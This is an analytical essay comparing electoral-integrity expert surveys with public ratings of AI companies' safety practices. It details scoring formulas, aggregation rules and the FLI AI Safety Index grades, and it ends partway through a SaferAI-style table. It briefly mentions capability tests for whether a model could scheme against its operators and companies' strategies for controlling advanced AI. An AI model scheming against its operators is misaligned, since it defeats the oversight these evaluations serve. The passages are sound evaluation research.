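# Expert-survey indices of electoral integrity as a model for rating AI developers' safety practices

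## Why experts are asked to score elections and AI companies

An expert survey is a questionnaire that researchers send to specialists so they can use their judgments as measurements. Social scientists use such surveys to study matters like corruption or civil liberties, which they can't measure directly with an instrument or look up in a register. Since 2012 the Electoral Integrity Project (EIP), an academic group, has asked specialists on each country how well its national elections went, and has converted their answers into a score from 0 to 100, the Perceptions of Electoral Integrity (PEI) index. Several organisations now rate the companies that build advanced AI in a similar way. In the most visible of these ratings, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded the safety practices of nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

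### Measuring by judgment

Suppose a town wants to compare its restaurants. It can use a thermometer to check whether a fridge is cold enough, but it has no such instrument for checking whether a restaurant is good, partly because "good" covers food, service and prices, and a restaurant can do well on one and badly on another. So the town sends a questionnaire to ten food critics. Each critic is a rater, a person whose judgment enters the score. Each question, such as how fresh the fish was, is an indicator (researchers also call a question in a questionnaire an item). If the town combines all the answers into one number per restaurant, that number is a composite index.

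Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. If restaurant critics unknowingly give higher marks to places with long wine lists, their ranking will partly be a ranking of wine lists, and nobody could discover this from the ranking alone.

Elections pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. Each of the other sources of evidence has a known weakness. Observer missions write detailed reports, but they do not go everywhere and they sometimes contradict one another. After Azerbaijan's presidential election of October 2013, observers from the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe reported ballot-box stuffing and intimidation of voters, while a delegation from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe found the election free and fair. Court cases expose illegal acts but miss legal ones, such as restrictions on who may vote. Opinion polls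 are a poor guide where the government controls the news, and most voters do not follow technical matters like the drawing of district boundaries. Statisticians also search the results for suspicious patterns, but they disagree on which tests to trust.

An election also has many parts, and their quality can differ widely. EIP divides what it calls the electoral cycle into eleven stages, from the election laws through voter registration and the campaign to the count and the conduct of the electoral authorities. For the US presidential election of November 2024, *Electoral Integrity Global Report 2025* (Garnett, James and Caal-Lam, 2025) reports scores, based on experts' answers, of 17 out of 100 for district boundaries and 80 for the vote count. A verdict of "fair" or "unfair" would hide that difference, as does the overall score of 54, so a reader who wants to know what was wrong with the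 election has to look at the scores for each stage.

EIP is one of several projects that work this way. The best-resourced is probably Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, which typically has five or more experts rate each indicator so that no one person's opinion decides a country's score. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts have taken part, covering over 600 attributes of democracy. V-Dem argues that when a country's rating on an indicator drops considerably, several experts have usually reached the same conclusion independently. This defence is reasonable, but it depends a good deal on how independent the experts are. Experts who read the same newspapers can all be wrong in the same direction, and adding more of them will not help much.

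### The Electoral Integrity Project

The political scientist Pippa Norris founded the Electoral Integrity Project (EIP) in 2012 and ran it at first from Harvard University and the University of Sydney. The project's *Perceptions of Electoral Integrity* page lists her as an author of every data release up to the seventh, in 2019. The eighth appeared in 2022 under Holly Ann Garnett of the Royal Military College of Canada and Toby James of the University of East Anglia, who have led the project since. Under Norris, EIP ran separate surveys within the United Kingdom, Russia, Mexico and the United States in addition to its worldwide survey. The 2016 American survey scored each state separately and set off a public dispute over whether North Carolina was still a democracy.

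As of December 2026, the newest release on the project's list is PEI 11.0, from July 2025. It covers 643 national elections in 170 countries between July 2012 and December 2024, including 57 in 2024. The survey excludes countries with fewer than 100,000 people and states, such as North Korea and Cuba, where only the ruling party's candidates can stand. In the table of each country's most recent election, scores range from 11 for Egypt to 89 for Sweden. No PEI release covers the 2025 elections yet, but in October 2026 the project published a joint study of them, *Review of the 2025 Year of Elections*, with International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy and elections.

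For each election, EIP tries to find at least forty political scientists or scholars in neighbouring fields who know the country's elections, and it surveys them about a month after the polls close. Garnett and colleagues received 375 completed questionnaires for the elections of 2024, a response rate of 10%, compared with 28% in the survey's first two years. Over the whole period the project has collected 5,605 assessments, or just under nine per election, but for 2024 the average was between six and seven. A low response rate can distort a score if the scholars who reply see the election differently from those who do not, which is hard to check because the second group left no answers.

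The project's definition of electoral integrity has also changed. Norris and colleagues originally defined it by international standards, meaning the treaties and conventions on elections that governments have endorsed. Garnett and James now define it by whether elections empower ordinary citizens, based on four principles. Contestation means that all parties can compete on fair terms, and participation means that people across the whole population take part. Deliberation means that debate is informed by evidence and free from hate, and adjudication means that the authorities follow the law and deal properly with complaints. EIP added questions in 2023 to fit the new definition, but kept a version of the index that uses only the original questions so that scholars can compare across years. The change seems defensible, but two people who quote "the PEI score" may be quoting measures of slightly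 different things.

In *What makes an election a good election?*, James, one of the project's leaders, describes the expert survey as one source among several. James and colleagues have also worked on measures that draw on election officials instead, because officials have experience that outside scholars may never see. The same gap between insiders and outsiders exists at AI companies and is probably wider, because elections take place at least partly in public, while most of a company's safety work happens on its own premises.

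### What there is to score in an AI company

An AI developer's safety practices are what the company does to prevent its systems from causing serious harm, as distinct from how any particular AI model behaves. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" for ordinary use on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, but all the models tested did worse when testers deliberately tried to get around their defences. Ratings of companies are supposed to cover what such test results don't show, such as whether the company would have delayed the product if the results had been bad.

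One such practice is testing for dangerous capabilities. Before releasing a model, a company or an outside group it invites tries to find out whether the model could, for instance, carry out AI research without human help or scheme against its operators. The effort put into the test matters as much as the result, because a half-hearted attempt to draw out a capability can make a model look weaker than it is.

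A company usually sets out its plans for such tests in a safety framework, a published policy on which AI risks it tests for and what it will do if they appear. Twelve companies published frameworks following a summit of governments and AI firms in Seoul in 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that frameworks usually include a timetable for the tests and some arrangement for internal and external oversight. They also describe when the company would halt development, which is when a worrying capability emerges before protections against it are ready.

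Raters also look at whistleblower rules, which determine whether employees can report dangers without being punished, and at disclosure, such as whether a company publishes test results, incidents or the standing instructions it gives its models. An outsider who scores only the text of a policy can miss what the company does in practice. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers think Meta's whistleblowing policy is of reasonable quality, but that Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company.

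### Why outsiders want the score, and who provides it

Much of the demand for ratings arises because companies write their own safety frameworks and can change them. The 2026 panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) brought this finding to a wider public but is not independent evidence for it. Anyone can compare the published commitments with their earlier versions, so the finding depends less on personal judgment than most of what the panel assessed.

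Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, point out that new legislation increasingly treats the companies' safety frameworks as a way to hold them to account and builds the frameworks into reporting requirements. If a law requires a company to publish a framework and follow it, the law's effect depends heavily on what the framework commits the company to, so someone has to read all twelve and judge which contain real obligations.

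A more basic reason to ask experts, and the one most like the case of elections, is that the outcomes that worry people most, such as a loss of human control over an AI system, have not occurred. So there is no accident rate to distinguish careful companies from lucky ones. Companies' own statements are not much help either. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the edition before the current one, described a persistent gap between published frameworks and actual practice across the industry, with companies still lacking independent oversight and measurable thresholds. Informed judgment by outsiders may therefore be the best evidence available, though it may still be poor evidence.

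Four groups do most of this work in public:

- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published its AI Safety Index since November 2024 and bases it on the averaged grades of an expert panel.
- SaferAI scores the text of the frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues did so with 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries.
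- METR compares the contents of the frameworks without ranking the companies.
- Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, produced a separate assessment of AI companies' risk management in April 2026, as eWeek noted in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

Some of these groups want to change the companies as well as describe them. SaferAI, in a statement that beSpacific reposted under the title *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, says it aims to improve risk management and make the firms that shape AI more accountable. The Future of Life Institute lists steps by which each company could raise its future scores with fairly modest effort. EIP likewise hopes that its data will help to improve elections. Using scores to encourage reform can make them less valid, however. The first recommendation to DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral is to publish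 a full safety framework, and a company could raise its score by publishing one to please the raters while changing nothing else.

The election survey is an obvious place to look for ways to improve ratings of AI companies. It has run for more than a decade, and EIP releases individual experts' answers, which has allowed other scholars to check its work. The FLI panel's individual grades are confidential. Those scholars and other critics have called EIP's scores unstable and in some cases absurd, and have accused the project of political bias. Some of these faults may be specific to elections or to EIP's methods, and some may come with any attempt to turn expert opinion into a number. The two cases also differ in scale, since nobody can be an expert on elections in 170 countries, while one reviewer can reasonably study nine companies. Raters of AI companies need to work out which parts of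 the election method are worth copying and which of its failures they would copy too.

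## How the Electoral Integrity Project turns answers into a score

EIP chooses whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. Norris explains these choices most fully in *Constructing expert indices measuring electoral integrity*, her reply to criticism from the statistician Andrew Gelman. She describes the method as of release 4.5, which covered 213 elections between mid-2012 and mid-2016. Her successors have changed how EIP combines the answers, but they find and question experts in much the same way.

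### Finding the experts

Scholars qualify as experts if they have demonstrated knowledge of a country's elections. Publications, membership of a relevant research network or a university job can each be enough to show this. The test is fairly loose, and Norris concedes that expert surveys in general have no clear definition of the population they sample from. Nobody has a complete list of experts on Gabon's elections, for example, so EIP cannot draw a random sample of them. EIP says its researchers search for names instead, with help from student interns at Emory University.

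EIP looks for about forty experts, roughly half of them domestic (by location or citizenship) and half international. The mix matters because Norris found that domestic experts rated elections significantly more favourably than international experts did. Experts who said they knew the election well also gave higher ratings. EIP can balance only its invitations, so the mix of replies depends on who answers.

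The project invites experts to take the survey about a month after the vote, when Norris expects judgments to have settled and memories to be fresh. She contrasts this with V-Dem, which asks its experts about elections as far back as 1900, and she doesn't think anyone can judge elections that old accurately. Her criticism seems fair, but a month is early for some questions, such as whether disputes were resolved through legal channels. A court case over a close election can easily last longer.

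For release 4.5, EIP received 2,417 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 29%. That was about eleven per election in 2016, compared with the five or more experts who usually rate a country for V-Dem. When Norris says that forty experts is far more than surveys like V-Dem use, she is comparing the number EIP invites with the number who actually rate a country for V-Dem. EIP's lead in actual respondents has since nearly disappeared. The number of replies and the response rate for 2024 imply around 65 invitations per election, so EIP seems to be inviting more people but receiving fewer replies.

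### What the experts answer

The Electoral Integrity Project's *Perceptions of Electoral Integrity questionnaire* has 49 statements, grouped into eleven stages, and takes about ten minutes. For each statement, the expert picks one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or chooses "don't know" or "not applicable".

| Stage | Number of statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral laws | 3 | "Electoral laws were unfair to smaller parties" |
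| Electoral procedures | 4 | "Elections were well managed" |
| Boundaries | 3 | "Boundaries favored incumbents" |
| Voter registration | 3 | "The electoral register was inaccurate" |
| Party registration | 5 | "Some opposition candidates were prevented from running" |
| Campaign media | 5 | "TV news favored the governing party" |
| Campaign finance | 5 | "Rich people buy elections" |
| Voting process | 8 | "The process of voting was easy" |
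| Vote count | 5 | "Votes were counted fairly" |
| Results | 4 | "The election led to peaceful protests" |
| Electoral authorities | 4 | "The election authorities were impartial" |

Some of the statements are favourable to the election and others are unfavourable. Mixing them is a standard precaution against respondents who tick "agree" for every statement, since their answers then largely cancel out.

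The statements are of very different kinds. Anyone could look up whether postal ballots were available, but whether the authorities were impartial is a matter of judgment, and "Rich people buy elections" is closer to an opinion about a whole political system. The answers also record how strongly an expert agrees with a statement, not how serious the problem was. Almost any large election has some fraudulent votes, so an expert who strongly agrees that there were some might be thinking of a dozen ballots or a million.

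### The arithmetic

EIP first gives each answer a number, reversing the scoring for unfavourable statements so that a higher number always means a better election. For example, strongly agreeing that boundaries favoured incumbents scores 1, and strongly disagreeing scores 5.

Few people know about everything from district maps to the security of ballot boxes, so experts leave some questions unanswered. EIP originally filled these gaps with estimates, using a method called multiple imputation by chained equations. A computer predicts each missing answer from the expert's other answers, based on how answers correlate across the survey. It works through the questions in turn and repeats the cycle until the predictions settle. The whole process runs several times with some random variation, and the spread between the runs indicates how uncertain the estimates are. EIP did this in groups that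 followed the eleven stages, so it estimated a missing answer about the vote count from other answers about the vote count.

With no gaps left, EIP adds up the points and rescales the total to run from 0 to 100. If there are *n* statements worth 1 to 5 points each, the lowest possible total is *n* and the highest is 5*n*, so the score is

100 × (total − *n*) / 4*n*.

For 49 statements, the total lies between 49 and 245. Norris says only that EIP standardises the total to 100 points, but EIP has published stage scores of exactly 0. These scores fit a formula that converts the lowest possible total to 0, whereas a simple percentage of the maximum could never fall below 20.

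In this invented example, one expert responds to five of the statements about an election. The government had excluded some of its opponents, but election day went smoothly.

| Statement | Answer | Points | As a score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections were well managed | Agree | 4 | 75 |
| Boundaries favored incumbents | Disagree | 4 (reversed from 2) | 75 |
| Some opposition candidates were prevented from running | Agree | 2 (reversed from 4) | 25 |
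| The process of voting was easy | Strongly agree | 5 | 100 |
| Votes were counted fairly | Don't know | 4 (estimated) | 75 |

The total is 19 points, so this expert's score is 100 × (19 − 5) / 20 = 70. EIP calculates the index this way for each expert separately, according to the catalogue entry *Perception of Electoral Integrity Index* by the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg. The election's score is the mean of the experts' scores. If two other experts' scores are 60 and 80, the election also gets 70.

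EIP also attaches a 95% confidence interval, based on the number of experts who replied. This range is meant to show how far the average might have differed with another set of experts. The usual large-sample formula is the average plus or minus 1.96 × *s* / √*m*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the experts' scores (how much they differ) and *m* is the number of experts. Here *s* is 10 and *m* is 3, so the interval runs from about 59 to 81. Statisticians would normally use a larger multiplier for so few people, which would more than double the width. If all forty invited experts had replied and disagreed as much, the interval would shrink to between 67 and 73. Norris warns that modest differences between scores are unlikely to be statistically significant. The interval also reflects only disagreement among the people who answered, so a mistake they all share does not widen it.

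### The same method for American states

EIP has applied almost the same procedure within the United States. Norris, Garnett and Grömping (2019), in *Electoral Integrity in the 2018 American Elections*, used the 49 statements to score all fifty states and the District of Columbia. They contacted at least twenty experts per state two weeks after the vote and sent three reminders. They received 574 responses, a rate of 17%. All the experts were political scientists at American universities, so the panel had no international half.

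The American survey averaged eleven replies per state, close to what the worldwide survey achieved in its early years, but the number ranged from 2 in Washington and Wyoming to 66 in California. Reusing the questions keeps the American scores comparable with those for other countries, but some statements, such as the one on whether citizens living abroad could vote, concern matters that federal law largely settles. These statements can do little to distinguish Vermont from Georgia, yet they count as much as the ones on district boundaries, where the states differ enormously.

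### The changes of 2024

Garnett, James and Caal-Lam (2024) report in *Electoral Integrity Global Report 2024* that they changed how the index is calculated in several ways with release PEI 10. They dropped two statements, on whether postal ballots and some form of internet voting were available, reasoning that countries make voting convenient in various ways and that neither of these is essential to electoral integrity. Under the old formula each statement was worth up to two points, so a country with good polling stations could lose up to four points for offering neither.

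EIP also abandoned multiple imputation because of growing concerns about the reliability of the estimates. It now uses mean substitution, which fills each gap with an average, evidently of the other experts' answers about that election. This method is easier to understand and check, but as Garnett and colleagues acknowledge, it may make the experts appear to agree more than they do, since every filled gap equals the average of the other answers. The confidence interval is then too narrow, and the error grows with the number of gaps.

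When no expert answers a question, EIP now leaves the gap and publishes no additive score (the sum of all the statements). Egypt's presidential election of December 2023 has no additive score, since EIP has no data on its boundaries stage, perhaps because a presidential election usually treats the whole country as one district and the statements do not apply. The older method would have supplied an estimate anyway, so the new rule seems a clear improvement.

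Egypt does have a score on the new concept index, which EIP now recommends for comparing countries. The score is 11, and it comes from two respondents. James and Garnett argue in *What is Electoral Integrity?* that a measure should follow from a theory of what elections are for, so EIP sorts statements under the four principles of its newer definition. It averages related statements into small groups, those groups into larger ones, the larger groups into a score for each principle, and the four principle scores into the index. Missing answers are left out of the averages.

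An average of averages gives a statement in a small group more weight than one in a large group. The statement about whether voters had a genuine choice is one of 47 in the additive index, or about 2% of the score, but since 2023 it has made up a twelfth of the concept index. District boundaries account for about 6% of the additive index and 2.5% of the concept index.

These differences can matter more than the experts' answers. For the 2022 American congressional elections, seven experts' answers produce an additive score of 58 and a concept score of 71. Boundaries were the weakest stage, at 19, and they count for less on the concept index. For Iran's 2021 presidential election, three experts' answers produce an additive score of 42 and a concept score of 26. The gap between the two elections is 16 points on the additive index and 45 on the concept index. The larger gap is surely closer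 to what most people would expect, but EIP produced it by regrouping the questions.

### Whether strength in one place should offset failure in another

The original index uses additive aggregation, so strength on one indicator can make up for failure on another. This fits badly with Norris's argument that any single "break in the chain" of the electoral cycle undermines integrity. James and Garnett, writing for the website Democracy Without Borders, likewise conclude that "elections are only as strong as their weakest part". Yet in a sum of 49 statements, the worst possible rating on one lowers an election's score by only about two points, which the other 48 can easily make up.

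Norris rejects the obvious remedy of giving more weight to the statements that matter most, such as those on legal limits to party competition, mainly because governments cheat in different ways. Most electoral autocracies (countries that hold multiparty elections which the ruling party has little chance of losing) redraw districts, intimidate voters, hand out favours or control the television news rather than ban opposition parties outright. She points out that the problems in Ethiopia, Syria, Belarus, Haiti and Burundi, all near the bottom of the ranking, differ sharply from one another. A heavy weight on legal bans would give too good a score to a government that relies on controlling television. She adds that even countries where parties have no legal right to organise are worth scoring, because their scores provide a benchmark for judging later elections.

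This is a good argument for asking about every method of cheating rather than choosing one in advance, but it does not justify adding up the answers. If a government needs only one method to win unfairly, a low score on any method should pull the total down, but in a sum, high scores on the other methods can offset it.

Leaving the statements unweighted still gives some stages more weight than others. The voting process has eight statements and boundaries have three, so how people cast their ballots counts for nearly three times as much as how authorities draw districts. This ratio comes from how many statements EIP happened to write for each stage, not from a theory of elections, and it changed again when EIP dropped two statements in 2024.

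The table below shows how much the rule matters by comparing the invented election with two variants. In one, the expert strongly agrees that the government barred opposition candidates. In the other, the expert is neutral on that statement and merely agrees that voting was easy. The weighted sum gives half the weight to the statement about opposition candidates, and the product multiplies the five scores as fractions of 100.

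| Rule | Agrees that candidates were barred | Strongly agrees | Neutral, with no glaring fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| Weighted sum | 53 | 41 | 63 |
| Minimum | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Product | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| Fifth root of the product | 64 | 0 | 69 |

An election from which the government excluded some opponents gets the same plain-sum score as one with no glaring fault, because easy voting made up the difference. The weighted sum separates them, but only because someone knew in advance where the fault would be.

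Using the minimum requires no such foresight and best fits the idea of a chain, but it discards nearly all the information in the experts' answers. Applied to the eleven stage scores that Garnett and colleagues report for 2022, it would give the United States 19, for its district boundaries, and Angola 18, for its voter registration. Hungary would get 8. This ranking seems less informative than the additive scores of 58, 31 and 46, respectively. The minimum is also unreliable when there are few respondents, since one expert's harsh or mistaken view of one stage can determine the result.

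Multiplying the scores uses all the information, but the product shrinks as statements are added. An election that scored 90 on each of 49 statements would end up with less than 1 out of 100. Taking the root of the product, which gives the geometric mean, solves this, but the score still drops unevenly. In the example, the geometric mean is 64 when the expert agrees that the government barred candidates, only six points below the plain sum, and falls to 0 when the expert strongly agrees. People draw the line between "agree" and "strongly agree" in different places, so that distinction should not change the score so much.

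Some statistical evidence also supports using the sum. Norris and colleagues report that it has a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92, where alpha measures how consistent the answers to a set of questions are, with a maximum of 1. They also used principal component analysis to find the weighted scale that best captures how the answers vary together, and it correlated with the sum at 0.99. For most elections, then, the weighted scale would produce nearly the same ranking as the sum. But alpha rises with the number of questions. With 49 questions, the standard formula gives an alpha of 0.92 even if the average correlation between any two is only about 0.2. Answers about the same election can therefore often conflict, and then the choice of rule for combining them matters.

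Because the score is a sum of the answers, an election scores higher when the opposition is silent. Turkmenistan's 2023 parliamentary election scored 0 for electoral laws and 2 for the electoral authorities, but 79 for the results stage, eleven points more than the United States received the year before. An election loses points on three of the four statements in that stage if parties challenge the outcome or people protest, even peacefully, and in Turkmenistan hardly anyone can do either.

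A possible compromise is to average the statements within each stage and then take the geometric mean of the eleven stages. Compared with a plain average of the stages, this would lower Hungary's 2022 score by about eight points, the United States' by about five and Angola's by about two. That pattern seems roughly right, since Hungary had some good stages and one very bad one, while Angola was poor in nearly all of them. But Turkmenistan's score would fall to 0 because of four respondents' ratings of its electoral laws.

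## How AI developers' safety practices are scored

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) collect evidence about the companies, and a panel of seven people chosen by FLI grades it, all working from the same file. EIP instead surveys a profession and relies on what its members already know. Most other public ratings of AI companies use no outside experts, and the people who study the evidence also give the scores.

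### What the AI Safety Index covers

The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, grades nine companies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose them mainly by how well their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, on 11 April 2026, and by whether they were still investing in the most advanced systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research.

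The index has 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests the company has carried out on its current flagship model | Whether independent experts could test the model before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Benchmark results, safeguards and real incidents | Whether the company marks AI output so that others can detect it |
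| Safety frameworks | 4 | The company's published policy on severe risks | Whether it sets measurable limits on risk |
| Existential safety | 4 | Preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | Whether it has a credible strategy for controlling such systems |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and whistleblowing | How good the whistleblowing policy is |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about products and risks, and public messaging | Whether it publishes the standing instructions it gives its models |

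As in the election survey, some indicators are factual, such as whether a company has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and others are matters of opinion, such as whether its strategy for controlling superhuman systems is credible. Companies get credit on one indicator for endorsing a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which is more a policy position than a safety practice. They get credit on another for answering FLI's own questionnaire.

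### The evidence file

FLI's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent it to the reviewers that day. Most of it came from the companies' own policy documents, research papers and technical reports on their models. The staff added benchmark results and interviews with company leaders, and used investigative journalism to cover practices that companies had not disclosed.

They arrange this material in grading sheets with a column for each company. The sheet on tests for dangerous capabilities, for instance, has a row on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's entry records that nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed Claude Opus 4.7 for help with known weapons. It also gives the company's conclusion, its reasons and the relevant pages of its report. DeepSeek's entry reads "Not Mentioned". A reviewer can therefore compare nine companies on one topic in a few minutes,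 but hardly any respondent to the election survey could do the same for nine countries.

The file also contains judgments by FLI's staff. In the row on cyberattacks, they note that Z.ai's GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI can find vulnerabilities in real software, but add that this is "not related to risk assessment". Anthropic's entry lists the same test as part of its safety evaluation. The staff may well be right to treat the two differently, since a company can publish such a score to show its model's capabilities rather than to assess its dangers. But they made this distinction before any reviewer saw the evidence, so if they were wrong, every reviewer who graded that domain started from the same mistake.

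Chinese companies are subject to laws and government standards that some reviewers may not know, so FLI explains in the file how those rules relate to each domain. The file also covers the relevant parts of the EU code and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois. FLI presents this material as context and lets reviewers decide how much weight to give it.

FLI cannot independently verify what companies say about themselves, so it assumes that their official reports are true. Its index also leaves out some very important practices. For example, it does not assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

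FLI emailed the companies a 35-question survey in April 2026 to fill some of the gaps. Sixteen of the questions are about whistleblowing, and others cover topics such as how the company tests models before using them internally and what ties it has to its outside evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered in earlier editions.

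The five companies that replied also took the top five places. This is probably partly because careful companies are more willing to answer questions, and partly because answering gives reviewers more to credit. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, so any other company that has one can get credit for it only by telling FLI. But Z.ai finished just 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, so a slightly different score would have broken the pattern.

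### From seven reviewers to one number

Six of the seven reviewers are academics, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a youth-led organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. FLI says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and because they had no conflicts of interest.

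Each reviewer grades every company, but only in the domains FLI assigns based on the reviewer's expertise. Reviewers give each company one letter grade per domain and do not have to score each indicator. The indicators have no fixed weights, so one reviewer may care most about outside testing and another about how hard the company tried to draw out dangerous capabilities. The grading scale describes absolute standards, so in principle all nine companies could get an A.

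FLI converts the letters to numbers on the scale that American universities use. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. FLI averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

Suppose three reviewers give a company B, C+ and C- for risk assessment. Those grades are worth 3.0, 2.3 and 1.7, so the domain score is 2.33. If the third reviewer had given a B- instead, the domain score would have been 2.67 and the company's overall score would have risen by 0.06. If *k* reviewers grade a domain, each grade has a weight of 1/(6*k*) in the overall score. That is 1/18 with three reviewers and 1/36 with six, so reviewers have more influence in a domain that few others grade.

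Because FLI averages by domain, a domain's weight does not depend on how many indicators it has. This avoids one of the problems with EIP's original index, where a stage counts for more if it has more statements. If FLI scored all 37 indicators separately and added them up, information sharing would make up 27% of the total and existential safety 11%. Instead, each makes up a sixth. Equal weights are still a choice, and someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI might think a sixth is far too little for existential safety.

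Readers cannot work out how much any single practice affects a developer's FLI grade. The effect of appointing an executive in charge of risk, for example, depends on what each reviewer thinks of it, and FLI keeps the individual grades confidential. By contrast, EIP's additive formula gives every statement the same known weight, so anyone can calculate how much a better answer would have raised the score.

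### The results

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Score | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
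| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 | F |

Three companies lead by a wide margin, with Meta behind them. Companies score lowest on existential safety, where the reviewers found that even the leaders had "no explicit safety strategy". The three leaders still got better grades than the rest in this domain because they publish relevant research and support outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk sensible but "entirely inadequate".

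Current harms is the only domain in which Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud score higher than Meta. Alibaba Cloud did better on the benchmarks than reviewers expected, while Meta's record includes a $375 million jury verdict related to children's safety. The domain covers both a model's performance on standard tests and what has happened to users of the company's products, and a company can do well on one and badly on the other. FLI acknowledges that the benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the harm.

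Anthropic's six letter grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but FLI reports an overall score of 2.66. FLI probably averages the exact domain scores and rounds them to letters only for display. In the example above, the company would get a C+ for risk assessment with either 2.33 or 2.67, since a B- starts at 2.7, so its overall score could change while every printed letter stayed the same.

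FLI also seems to round grades down rather than to the nearest letter. For all nine companies, the average of the printed letters is below the reported score, by between 0.06 (Google DeepMind) and 0.31 (Z.ai). Rounding to the nearest letter would probably have put some averages above the reported score. The overall grades also fit rounding down. Anthropic received a C+ for a 2.66, which is much closer to a B-, and OpenAI received a C for a 2.28, which is only 0.02 short of a C+. OpenAI's C is from FLI's scorecard, although the text beside it lists a C+.

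This matters most at the bottom of the scale, because no grade lies between D-, at 0.7, and F, at 0. Axios reported failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. If FLI rounded to the nearest letter, xAI and DeepSeek would get a D- and only Mistral would fail, by about 0.02. The numerical scores are therefore a better guide than the letters, though FLI's headline findings and the press coverage rely heavily on the letters.

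Small differences between the scores do not mean much either. The letter grades alone would average 0.68 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.57 for Z.ai, yet Z.ai's reported score is 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud's. In a domain with three reviewers, the order would probably reverse if one of them raised Alibaba Cloud's grade from D- to D.

Like EIP's original index, the AI Safety Index combines domain scores additively, so Anthropic's B+ for sharing information partly offsets its D+ on existential safety. If each company's overall grade were its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

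This stricter rule has some merit, because explaining its products clearly doesn't make up for a company's lack of a credible plan to control what it builds. But the rule would treat Meta and Mistral as equals, even though Meta has the better grade in every domain except the one where both failed. Publishing the lowest domain grade beside the average would give readers both pieces of information without extra work.

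### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI rates only what companies have committed to in writing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, rated the frameworks of twelve companies and ignored everything else the companies had published. The earlier ratings, from 2024, had covered all public documents. SaferAI narrowed the scope partly because large companies publish more, which could give them an unfair advantage, and partly because a research paper may describe something a company did once and never repeated.

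The 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (reducing them to an acceptable level) and governing the whole process. Each criterion comes with a checklist. For example, scorers check whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. They can give a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Vague language earns less credit, so a company that says "we may consider" pausing development scores lower than one that says "we will" pause it.

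One researcher initially assessed three dimensions, and a second assessed governance. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent across companies, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This produces a single agreed score, whereas FLI averages separate opinions. The process removes careless errors, but the final score no longer shows how far reasonable people differ.

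A scoring sheet from July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), uses the same system of weighted criteria. Governance makes up a quarter of the total, and decision-making makes up a quarter of governance. Four criteria count equally towards decision-making:

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every key risk has a clearly defined owner | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
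| A management risk committee meets regularly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
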